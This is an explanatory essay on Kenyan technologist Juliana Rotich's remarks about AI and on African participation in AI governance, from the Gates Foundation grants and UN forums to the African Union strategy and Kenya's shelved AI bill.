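# Juliana Rotich on African participation in global AI policy and governance

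## Who Juliana Rotich is and what she has said about AI

Juliana Rotich (born 1977) is a Kenyan technologist and entrepreneur. She co-founded Ushahidi, a platform that maps reports from people in a crisis, and has since worked in internet access, mobile money and digital public services. In 2023 she agreed to join a committee of outside experts that advises the Gates Foundation on the ethics and safety of AI. Her few, short public remarks on AI are about who makes AI systems, whose data goes into them and who benefits. These questions are part of a larger dispute about how much say Africans should have over the rules for a technology built mostly by companies outside Africa.

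People on all sides of that dispute speak of the Global North, meaning the richer industrialised countries, and the Global South, meaning poorer or formerly colonised countries, including nearly all of Africa. The labels are imprecise, but Rotich uses them.

### Career

Rotich took a degree in computer science at the University of Missouri–Kansas City and worked with databases for American companies before Ushahidi, whose name is Swahili for "testimony". After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 led to violence, witnesses sent in reports by text message and email, and the Ushahidi software mapped them (Sakwa K, 2023, *Safaricom's Juliana Rotich Joins Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Board*). The code was open source, so anyone could adapt it, and groups went on to use it in Haiti, Chile, Japan and elsewhere. It has been used in over 160 countries, according to a Princeton University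 lecture announcement, *Juliana Rotich, Information Technologist and Entrepreneur, Kenya*. Rotich was Ushahidi's executive director from 2011 to 2015.

She also co-founded iHub, a shared workspace and incubator for young technology entrepreneurs in Nairobi, and BRCK, which makes a rugged WiFi device with its own power supply for places where the electricity fails. By 2020 BRCK was the largest provider of public WiFi in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Black Heroes of the Internet* (Nash, 2020). In 2022 Rotich moved to Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company behind the mobile-money service M-Pesa, to run its work on financial integrations, according to The Standard's *Juliana Rotich to head Safaricom's fintech integration unit*. She has been involved with AI mostly through boards and committees: a Kenyan ministerial taskforce in 2018, the Gates committee, and the board of Atlas AI, which CIO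 Africa describes as an analytics platform for predicting things like crop yields and economic well-being. Earlier, in 2014 and 2015, she served on a UN advisory group on data.

Biographies differ on her current job. A 2025 profile from AAE Speakers, a booking agency, lists her as chief executive of Electronic Citizens Solutions, a Kenyan company in digital public infrastructure (shared systems that public services run on, such as those for identity and payments). An undated World Economic Forum profile and a 2023 Doha Forum biography place her at Safaricom. In November 2025 Princeton University called her a former member of Safaricom's board of directors, but it may have meant the board of a subsidiary, Safaricom Money Transfer Service Limited, where CIO Africa lists her as having a seat. The booking agency's version is probably right, since it is later than the Doha Forum biography and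 fits with her having left Safaricom, but no second source has been found to confirm it.

### The August 2023 statement

Rotich's fullest statement on AI is a one-paragraph comment she supplied for a Gates Foundation announcement in August 2023. The foundation was announcing nearly 50 grants for projects using large language models, AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and carry out tasks.

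Rotich began with technology in general, saying that its advances too often bring "uneven benefits" because of "existing patterns of discrimination, inequality, and bias". The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, gives a different cause in *The first principles guiding our work with AI*, where he says people in poor places miss out mainly because they lack access to innovation. Getting the same tools to more people, sooner and more cheaply, would solve most of the problem if Suzman is right, but it could also spread discrimination and bias if Rotich is.

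In her view, AI was no exception, because most of the tools came from the Global North. Later evidence supports this, at least for Kenya. Kaaniru (2025) writes in *Ethical AI Development in Kenya* that most AI tools used in Kenyan education, farming, health and business come from large foreign companies and organisations with the money to develop them.

Rotich then said that the makers of these tools rely on data from poorer regions that is "often incomplete or inaccurate". A language model learns statistical patterns from its training data, so where that data is thin or wrong, the model uses patterns from elsewhere. Suzman describes the same mechanism and accepts that it makes errors and inherited bias significantly more likely. But a Nairobi company that trains on the same poor records will get the same poor results, so moving the programmers to Kenya does little unless someone also pays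 for better data. Kaaniru writes in an article from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, that Kenyan developers often build on foreign tools and datasets because good data on local populations is lacking.

Her last sentence was "Solutions can be transformative when they are locally inspired." She said only that such solutions "can" be transformative, not that local projects generally beat imported ones, and she gave no comparison. Ushahidi is the obvious example in her favour, since it was built in response to a local emergency and people on other continents then found it useful. She seems to hold this view consistently, as the Platform Cooperativism Consortium advertised one of her talks as emphasising local solutions and scaling them "through translation". It is less clear how far the Ushahidi example applies to AI. A small team could build all of Ushahidi on ordinary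 phones and web servers, but training a large language model from scratch takes specialised chips, data centres and a great deal of money, so a local team will usually adapt a model that somebody else has trained.

### From design to rules

If, as these claims suggest, tools go wrong because their makers lack good data and do not know the users, there is a decent case that people who live with a problem should help choose it, check the data and test the result. This goes slightly further than what Rotich said. She asked for AI built "with the needs of the end user in mind", and a company in California could try to do that by sending researchers to Kisumu for a few months. She asked for more in her remark about local inspiration, but a firm elsewhere could still end up controlling an idea that started in Kenya.

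Deciding who should write the rules requires a further premise. One possible premise is that fairness requires giving people a say in the rules for technology that affects them, whatever their expertise. Another is that rule-makers without local experience will make the same sort of mistake as tool-makers without local data. For example, a regulator who tests a medical chatbot only in English might approve one that misleads patients in Swahili.

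Fairness would justify giving Kenyans a voice even over rules that foreigners could draft well. The argument from knowledge is easier to check against cases but supports a weaker conclusion, because a standards body could satisfy it by consulting Kenyan experts without giving them a vote. Rotich asserted neither premise in August 2023. Someone could accept all of her statement and still think that Kenyan engineers should build for Kenyan clinics under standards that others draft, as makers of phones and bank cards do in most of the world.

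### What the 2023 grants moved, and what they left in place

The grants she was commenting on show the same gap in practice. The Gates Foundation aimed its call at researchers in low- and middle-income countries and received more than 1,300 proposals within two weeks, over 80% of them from those countries. It chose nearly 50 projects in 17 countries, fewer than one proposal in 25. It offered each project up to $100,000 and put the total at $5 million.

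The winners had specific users in view. One project was to help frontline health workers in India manage high-risk pregnancies. Another would tailor farming advice to individual smallholders in Uganda, where pests and crop diseases can ruin a harvest. There was coaching for teachers in Mali, and in Nigeria a voice-to-text service with financial advice for women who farm or run businesses in rural areas. These are the kind of ideas that people close to the problem tend to have, and the flood of proposals makes it hard to argue that poorer countries have nobody who wants to do such work. (It shows less about how many could do it well. Two weeks is long enough to write a proposal and not much else.)

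But the foundation asked applicants to build on existing technologies, and $100,000 pays for developing and testing an application but is far too little to develop a new model. So the grants moved the design of applications to the Global South, but not the design of the models underneath. The foundation also chose the technology, set the maximum grant and selected the winners. Its announcement described no role for Rotich's committee in that selection.

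The committee's role is advisory. Suzman wrote that its members, all from outside the foundation, would share insights on programme design and ethical practice, help hold the foundation and its grantees accountable, and advise on guarding against bias and unintended consequences. Neither Suzman nor the grant announcement describes any power to stop a project. Sakwa K's headline overstates Rotich's role by describing her as joining the foundation's board, although Rotich's own LinkedIn post, quoted in the article, used the phrase "AI and Ethics Board".

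### The objection from global health

In November 2023, a sociologist at the University of Vermont and two ethics researchers, one at Oxford and one at the University of Cape Town, opposed the initiative in a *BMJ Global Health* editorial, *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative* (Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure, 2023). They argue that the grants continue the foundation's long habit of offering "magic bullet" technical fixes for health inequalities with historical and political roots. In their view, pushing language models into health systems that are already fragile and fragmented risks doing far more harm than good.

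In a rural clinic with one nurse and no ambulance, a chatbot could correctly flag a dangerous pregnancy and the patient would still have no ambulance. If it flagged the wrong patient, it would use up the nurse's afternoon. Both outcomes would be the same whether the programmer lived in Seattle or Kampala. The objection therefore applies to Rotich's statement as well as the foundation's plans, because local inspiration improves the tool, while Shaffer and his co-authors are worried about the conditions in which it is used.

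Shaffer and colleagues were not against technology as such, and wrote that new tools have often improved life "for those with access and control over their use". In her paragraph, Rotich discusses access and, up to a point, design, but does not mention control.

The foundation's defenders can reply that the editorial's word "imposition" doesn't fit well with a thousand proposals from the countries in question. That reply is only partly convincing, because researchers who need money will propose whatever a funder is paying for. A better reply is that the foundation had already conceded much of the danger. Suzman warned that badly managed tools could reinforce bias, perpetuate inequality and spread misinformation. He committed the foundation to start with a limited set of uses, scale up as evidence came in and treat low-income countries as partners in design. His colleague Zameer Brey is bolder.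 In Exemplars News' *It's an understatement to say AI will be a game changer*, Brey looks forward to every frontline health worker being able to diagnose a heart problem by holding a smartphone to a patient's chest, and treats bias as a real problem but no reason to slow down.

The best reply to the editorial's prediction that these tools will do more harm than good is evidence of their results. An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 patient visits, according to figures cited in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* (2026), which argues that the optimism around such numbers hides a deeper problem. If the figures are right, they are strong evidence against the prediction, at least for that tool in those clinics. They do not address the editorial's other claim, that technical projects leave the causes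 of bad health care alone. Answering that claim would require knowing whether the same money spent on nurses, drugs or transport would have done more, which a comparison of error rates with and without the software cannot show.

In January, Fortune (2026) reported on a $50 million partnership between the foundation and OpenAI, ten times the size of the 2023 round. It will begin in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. A month later, the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced $60 million, shared with the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, for locally led evaluations of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. Wellcome said there is limited evidence about how well such tools work in practice. Having local researchers evaluate the tools is closer to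 what Rotich asked for than having them only apply the tools. But evidence was supposed to come before scale, and the foundation announced its thousand-clinic target before it announced the evaluations, though starting in a single country is arguably the cautious step that Suzman had in mind.

### African languages

Rotich's point about data is easiest to see with language. A model trained on little Swahili text has few examples from which to learn how Swahili speakers phrase things, and several of the 2023 projects would work only if farmers, teachers or nurses could use them in the languages they speak.

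The Kenyan computer scientist Shikoh Gitau thinks the problem goes beyond the smaller languages. Data2X's *Rethinking AI, Why Africa is Poised to Lead the Next Wave* describes even Swahili, which has many speakers, as poorly represented in AI systems, which miss its context, idioms and tone. Gitau also sees a mismatch that more text alone might not fix. She argues that many African communities treat knowledge as something families and networks hold in common, while AI systems reflect the individualistic cultures they come from. On this view, a model could produce flawless Swahili and still give advice that assumes a patient decides alone.

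This is an informed opinion that doesn't show how large the gap is. To measure it, a tester would ask the same model the same questions in English and Swahili, have fluent speakers check the translations, and compare the scores. The tester would need to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models, and a good result in Swahili would not carry over to a language with far less written text. Gitau's second complaint is harder to test this way, since a translated exam keeps the assumptions of whoever wrote the original.

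### Misinformation and platform incentives

Rotich's other recorded remarks on AI come from a panel at a science communication forum in Nairobi in February 2025. *Challenging misinformation in the age of AI* (Wandera, 2025), written by a policy manager who attended, paraphrases her remarks without quoting her.

The speaker's identity is somewhat uncertain. Wandera introduces her as "co-founder and Executive Director of Ushahidi". Rotich is a co-founder, but she had left the director's post ten years earlier. The current director is another Kenyan technologist, Angela Oduor Lungati. The host of an Oxford podcast, Lungati and Green (2026), *Data-centred technology and building AI for humanity*, introduces her by that title. Lungati also writes about inclusive AI, so Wandera could conceivably have confused the two. The organiser's page, Alliance for Science's *The Future of Science Communications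 Forum*, lists only the keynote speakers, so it doesn't settle the question. Wandera names Rotich repeatedly, so an out-of-date job title seems the more likely mistake, and the remarks are probably hers.

According to Wandera, Rotich argued that AI-generated content can speed up the spread of misinformation because of platforms' incentives. Social media companies earn money from attention, so their systems favour posts that people react to, true or not, and AI makes such posts very cheap to produce. Rotich and her fellow panellist Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called for more openness about the use of AI, including watermarks (signals in a piece of content that identify it as machine-made). They also wanted oversight involving several kinds of stakeholder and governance that keeps up with the technology. Rotich emphasised that users can protect their data, press for transparency,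 and learn what AI can do. She suggested material from two American organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Humane Technology, although she favours local solutions.

The remedies only partly address the problem. A watermark can show viewers that a machine made a video, but it gives a platform that profits from the video no new reason to show it to fewer people, and a propagandist can use a generator that adds no watermark. Better-informed users help a little. Changing the incentives through regulation or money, so that accuracy pays better than engagement, would address Rotich's point directly. Wandera lists this change among the policy issues the session raised, without crediting it to any one speaker.

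Thigo came closest to supplying the missing premise about rules. He argued that technology companies are hard for any one country to regulate because they operate across borders, and that countries in the Global South often have weak rules to begin with. He therefore wanted their officials and scientists to have the skills to take a real part in international forums. This argument rests on the limits of national power and does not depend on who designs the tools. Rotich may well agree with it, but Wandera attributes it to Thigo.

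Rotich was due to give an Africa Impact Lecture at Princeton University on 20 November 2025. The university's announcement credits her with influencing conversations on "innovation, governance, and ethical tech" but doesn't give a title or summary of the talk, and no recording or report of it has turned up. No detailed proposal from Rotich on international AI rules has turned up either, nor has any criticism by her of a named American, European or Chinese law.

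## Whether African seats in global forums change the rules

Rotich has had seats in international discussions of data and AI since 2014, and none is known to have come with the power to make rules. She got the first in August 2014, when Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, named her one of 24 experts to advise him on the "data revolution", the rapid growth in digital data and in ways of using it. He wanted advice on closing gaps in countries' data and strengthening their statistical offices (*About the Independent Expert Advisory Group*, 2014). The other members included South Africa's chief statistician, Pali Lehohla, and Rakesh Rajani, a Tanzanian campaigner for public accountability (*Independent Expert Advisory Group Members*).

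Ban was free to ignore their report of November 2014, but one of its proposals, a UN World Data Forum, did come about, as Data-Pop Alliance's *Announcement of UN World Data Forum Program Committee* records. So an advisory seat can lead to something new, though in this case it was another forum for discussion. Nearly nine years later, Rotich was still complaining about data from poorer regions.

In October 2023 she joined a panel in Dakar at the annual meeting of Grand Challenges, a family of research grant programmes. The other panellists, according to Grand Challenges' *AI for the World* (2023), were Bill Gates, Rwanda's health minister, Sierra Leone's chief minister and Rachel Adams, who ran the AI programme at a South African think tank, Research ICT Africa. People working in Africa therefore had four of the five seats, and Gates, whose foundation was funding the grants, had the fifth,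 but the panel had no decisions to make. The organisers' summary describes the speakers as stressing equity and inclusion but doesn't identify who said what, and no transcript has been found. Research ICT Africa had a more practical role because it was already helping the foundation's grantees with the ethics of their projects (Research ICT Africa, 2023).

The Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, also lists Rotich as a speaker. Its page about her gives a biography but no session or remarks, and the forum has no power over AI rules either.

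### How outside rules reach a Kenyan developer

The EU's AI Act covers companies outside Europe if they sell an AI system in the EU or if people there use its output. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so a Nairobi start-up that sold applicant-ranking software to a firm in Hamburg would have to document the system, check its data, manage its risks and make sure a person can overrule it, just as a German rival would. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

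American rules can affect a company that sells nothing abroad. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A Kenyan clinic whose software ran on one of them would have needed a substitute for almost three weeks, even though it had broken no rule.

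China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Kenyan bank could keep sending questions to a restricted model in China, but might not get a copy to run on its own servers, which it would want if it had to keep customers' data in Kenya. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

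No African government has a vote on the European rules or on the American and Chinese controls. The start-up in the first example can avoid the European rules by staying out of Europe, but the clinic and the bank can't avoid the American and Chinese controls, because those apply to their suppliers.

### Where Kenya does have a vote

Standard-setting is different. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, runs a committee on AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts often rely on them. The Hamburg firm might refuse to buy from anyone not certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

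Each country has one national body, and Kenya's is the Kenya Bureau of Standards. A body can join the committee as a participating member, which must vote on drafts, or as an observer, which follows the work and may comment. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If the only votes came from 30 participating members, eight votes against would block a draft, so a few African bodies with a few allies could in principle block one.

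By the time of that vote, though, working groups of experts have settled most of the wording. ISO doesn't pay these experts, so their employers or national bodies have to cover their travel and working time. Joining by video saves the air fare, but someone still has to pay the expert's salary. A big technology company can keep someone on this work all year, which is hard for a bureau that also has to test cooking oil and cement.

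### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can set or enforce rules. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI and present a report to the Dialogue each year. They serve as individuals, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so an African scientist on the panel does not speak for an African government.

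Eight of the panel's 40 members are African, going by the countries listed in the UN's *Panel Members*: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. None is Kenyan, although the Ethiopian member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Africa has a fifth of the seats, which is roughly its share of the world's population but somewhat less than its share of UN member states (54 of 193).

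Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities outside Africa, in Luxembourg, the United States, Switzerland and Canada, though one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Eight panel members have posts at American universities, although only two members are listed under the United States. Where members work may not matter much if the purpose of African seats is fairness, but it matters more if the purpose is local knowledge, because a Senegalese professor at Princeton may know Senegal well without having to run a laboratory there.

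The Assembly had created both bodies by consensus, but when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). More than 70 countries did not vote.

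The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers, but EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200.

The main result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw "four areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

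- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone.

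The third point leaves out a disagreement. EJIL: Talk! points out that the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes nearly all of Africa, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all appealed to human rights law in their own statements. Yet Uruguay's delegation also delivered the bloc's statement, according to the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), so Uruguay apparently held a view that it did not get into the bloc's text. African governments that speak through the bloc likewise gain influence from its size but may have to leave out whatever its members disagree about.

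The delegations were closer to agreement on access to the technology, which, according to EJIL: Talk!, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the next session in New York in May 2027, so no African country will have chaired either of the first two sessions.

### What should come first

People who want Africa to have more influence disagree about where to start. Some would start with seats, because they think whoever defines a problem also limits the possible answers. People from countries with reliable electricity and plenty of data might spend two days discussing cyberattacks and never get to a farming chatbot that doesn't know the local name for a pest. They would then fund work on cyberattacks. On this view, if African countries wait until they have more expertise, others will already have set the agenda.

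Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Dialogue that AI is too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, describing many states as "eager to finally have a say". Gill and López were both running the process they praised. But Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 in February, similarly called for "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance.

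Others put capacity first. A delegate whose ministry has nobody able to test a model can ask for safe AI, but she cannot tell whether a proposed safety test would catch the failures that matter in her country. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Dialogue that countries in the Global South generally lack the ability to evaluate systems, audit their security and set standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, in Chinese). He recommended open-source AI that countries can adapt to local needs and praised China's training efforts through the UN. That advice would also suit Chinese developers, but the gap in capacity is real.

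The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that developing countries set up, goes further. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that countries without these abilities risk depending on outside AI, including systems trained on their own national data. The South Centre also wants financing and measurable progress, but the co-chairs' summary offers neither. The co-chairs call "sustained investment" essential, but their four points contain no sum, date or payer.

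Even getting to the meeting takes money. At preparatory talks in April 2026, the Group of 77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). Capacity can also lead to seats. According to IDRC, the Canadian agency involved, three of the UN panel's members came through AI4D, a research programme that Canada and Britain fund. That foreign funding is a little uncomfortable for anyone who hopes capacity will bring independence.

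A more sceptical view is that forums matter less than bargaining with the companies and states that control the technology. Two civil-society coalitions from the Global South, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, supplied much of the evidence for this view in July 2026. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports their claim that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. If so, an African delegation could win its arguments in Geneva and still have to accept a supplier's terms. The American objection in February also supports this view, because a government that thinks AI will decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century" is unlikely to let the General Assembly restrain it.

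On this view, an African health ministry would do better to bargain with what suppliers want from it. It could, for example, withhold a contract or access to patient records until a company agreed to local testing and a guaranteed period of service. But most African countries are small customers and a supplier can refuse to deal with them, so they would probably have to bargain together. The coalitions have not given up on forums. They addressed their statement to the Dialogue, and CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy group that published it, says it wants affected communities to have a meaningful role in shaping AI's future.

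These views are partly compatible, since a country can send delegates, train engineers and negotiate contracts at the same time. They differ on what to fund first and what to expect when delegates from poorer countries attend. If a lack of seats is the main obstacle, their attendance should change the text in ways that affect later decisions. If the main obstacle is a lack of capacity, the delegates should win general phrases but lose on technical detail. If control of the technology matters most, the wording could change considerably while suppliers carry on as before.

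### Two tests

The drafting of the UN panel's rules is a partial test. Under a June 2025 draft (UN, 2025), the Secretary-General would choose members for their expertise, with geographic and gender balance, and give due consideration to states' nominations. The July draft (UN, 2025) added wording about candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". The UN says it applied a criterion of this kind when it chose the 40 members.

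The text moved in the direction the Group of 77 wanted, but the drafts don't show who asked for the change, so crediting African delegates would be a guess. It is also unclear whether the new wording made any difference, because the earlier draft already required geographic balance and might well have led to the same eight Africans. The phrase is general and sets no quota, which fits the capacity view slightly better than the others.

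An older dispute over medicines is a better test because the African delegates' part in it is clear. In 2001, with AIDS killing millions, the African Group at the World Trade Organization pushed for a statement that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Ministers adopted one that November, the *Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*. It left a gap, because permission to copy a drug is of little use to a country with no drug factories. A 2003 waiver let such countries import copies, but the procedure was so cumbersome that for more than a decade only Rwanda used it, to buy an HIV medicine from a Canadian firm.

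In that case African seats changed the rules, but the lack of factories limited what the change was worth. The declaration probably also helped with bargaining, because a government that may lawfully copy a drug can bargain harder over its price. The equivalent shortage today is of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs. But the trade delegates were arguing about a binding treaty, while the UN Dialogue has nothing binding to amend. A seat there is likely to be worth less than one at ISO, where Kenya can vote on standards that its companies may have to meet. This is a reason to spend scarce money on a few engineers who can follow a standard from the first draft before paying for larger delegations to Geneva.

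Rotich has not taken a side. Her 2023 statement is closest to the capacity view, because she complained of poor data and wanted local people to inspire solutions, but she was talking about tools rather than rules. Her call in Nairobi for multi-stakeholder oversight gives some support to those who want more seats, though in the surviving account she did not say which forums she meant or whether the stakeholders should have votes. She also blamed platforms' incentives for spreading misinformation, a complaint about corporate power, but she is not on record as saying how an African government should bargain with a company. She has accepted many advisory seats, which suggests she thinks advice is worth giving but doesn't show whether she would put additional money into delegates' travel, datasets or lawyers to negotiate contracts.

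## Regional cooperation, the African Union and Kenya's position

Rotich has said more about linking African countries to one another than about representing them abroad. In 2014 she told the audience at Design Indaba, a design conference in South Africa, that there was "great opportunity in interconnecting the insides of Africa", referring to internet connections. According to Google Arts & Culture's account of the talk, undersea cables had brought the internet to the coasts along the old trade routes, but exchange across borders within Africa was still missing. Lionesses of Africa, a network for women entrepreneurs, republished the remark in 2017, so it can look newer than it is.

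In her other remark on the subject, Rotich said she wanted Africans to visit one another's countries, so that trade within Africa would be "not just the thing that people talk about" at World Economic Forum meetings. Hawken (2016) published the remark in *Quote of the Day by Juliana Rotich* in August 2016, but a longer version had appeared in Lionesses of Africa's *Quote of the Day* in June 2015.

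The most recent evidence is an advertisement from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes online businesses owned by their workers or users. It said Rotich would discuss "cross-border connectivity and collaboration across the continent" in a session at a joint conference in Mombasa on 4–8 November 2024. The Consortium had the last three days, according to the Co-operative University of Kenya's *The Second Co-operative Movement Stakeholders' Annual Conference* (2024), so she was due to speak between 6 and 8 November. The wording is the organiser's, and no recording or transcript has been found. The advertised themes (local solutions, translation, creative networks, the BRCK device) are nearly the same as those of her 2014 talk. The organiser may have worked from an old account of that talk, so the advertisement is weak evidence of what she thought in 2024.

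None of these remarks is about AI law. Better connections between countries would help with AI, since a hospital can't make much use of a shared data centre across the border if the connection is slow. But someone could want cheaper cables and more trade and still prefer each country to write its own AI rules.

### The African Union's plan

The Executive Council of the 55-member African Union (AU) adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy's acknowledgements list Rachel Adams, who was on the Dakar panel with Rotich in 2023, but not Rotich.

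The AU asks each member state to write a national AI strategy, train and keep specialists, support start-ups and put its own money into AI. It also wants states to check whether existing laws, such as those on data protection, already cover the harms AI can cause, and to fill any gaps. The AU Commission is to draw up a five-year implementation plan, run training, and help governments agree on common positions before big international meetings. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions and raising money. A review is due in 2027, and the second phase, for the main projects, is to start in 2028.

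The strategy is a policy document, not a treaty, so it is not binding and carries no penalties for governments that ignore it. The African Union gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for implementing it through their national strategies. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori reasonably call it a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules.

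Two other documents from 2025 address many of the same issues. The *AI Roadmap for Africa*, from the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, covers the same period, 2025 to 2030. The African Declaration on AI came out of a summit in Kigali in April 2025, and 49 countries endorsed it. Its best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and charitable money. Neither document is a treaty, and endorsing the declaration does not oblige a government to pay anything.

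By December 2026 the first phase of the AU strategy is almost over, and the clearest progress is in the publication of national strategies. In 2024 the AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya and several others have since published theirs. No public account of money paid into or out of the $60 billion fund has turned up. Businesses have made more concrete plans. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African telecoms and data centre company, announced in 2025 that it would install Nvidia's AI chips in South Africa first and later in Kenya and other countries. Foreign donors have also committed money, for example through the Gates Foundation and OpenAI's programme for clinics.

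This pattern is awkward for the AU, which wrote that AI in Africa should depend mainly on investment from within the continent. In the same document it called funding from Africa's private sector "insignificant".

### Kenya's path from taskforce to shelved bill

Kenya began earlier than most, in 2018, when its information minister appointed a taskforce on AI and blockchain (a way of keeping shared records that are hard to alter). Bitange Ndemo, a former top official in the ministry, chaired it, and Rotich was a member. The taskforce's 2019 report recommended investment in infrastructure and skills, and rules that would protect citizens without stopping companies from experimenting. The taskforce also saw uses for the technologies in public records such as land titles, where forged or missing papers have long been a source of corruption. Nothing shows which of these recommendations Rotich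 wrote or argued for.

Kenya's government launched a National AI Strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. The strategy focuses on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, with the stated aim of making Kenya a regional leader in AI. Some people in Kenyan technology policy thought it was premature and too influenced by the EU's approach of regulating AI by level of risk, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. If they are right, European rules affect Kenya through its own ministries' policies as well as through its exporters.

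In 2026 Kenyan senators tried to go further than a strategy, which is not law, with a motion and a bill. Senator Karungo Thang'wa was due to give notice of a motion on AI and innovation policy on 26 March, but the Deputy Speaker deferred it, as Parliament of Kenya's *Senate Debates* (2026) records. According to the motion's text, which the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo has published, the lack of a "comprehensive framework" could hold back local start-ups. A week later the Senate gave a first reading to the Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu.

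The bill would have created an AI Commissioner to register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints. It would also have created an authority to set standards and run sandboxes, in which start-ups test products under supervision. Offenders would have faced fines of up to 5 million shillings (a little under $40,000) or a percentage of turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences including harmful deepfakes. The commissioner's office would also have worked to align Kenya's approach with global standards, including the EU's AI Act, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*.

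In October the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill as too harsh for a young industry. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, considers this concern fair because Kenya's AI sector consists largely of start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. A large foreign company can hire people to keep compliance records, but a team of five in Nairobi would have to stop building its product to do so. Ngugi also accepts that the rejection leaves a gap. The Data Protection Act of 2019 offers some protection around automated decisions, but Kenya has no AI-specific law.

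Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee has since recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy. There is a reasonable case for this order, since the country would decide what it wants before a law imposes prison terms. But Kenya has had a taskforce report since 2019 and a strategy since 2025, and a third document may not settle much that the first two left open. In the meantime, there is little official guidance. The Kenya Bureau of Standards circulated a draft code of practice for AI in 2024, but such codes are voluntary.

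### Common rules or national ones

A Nairobi company that sells credit-scoring software in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania may one day have to satisfy three regulators about the same product. With common African rules, it could prepare one set of documents. Common rules would also give governments more bargaining power with foreign companies. In April, Ngugi (2026) argued in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* that Kenya could not compel foreign firms to open up their code on its own. A company that disliked Kenyan rules could leave and lose few customers, but it would think harder about leaving a continent of more than 1.4 billion people.

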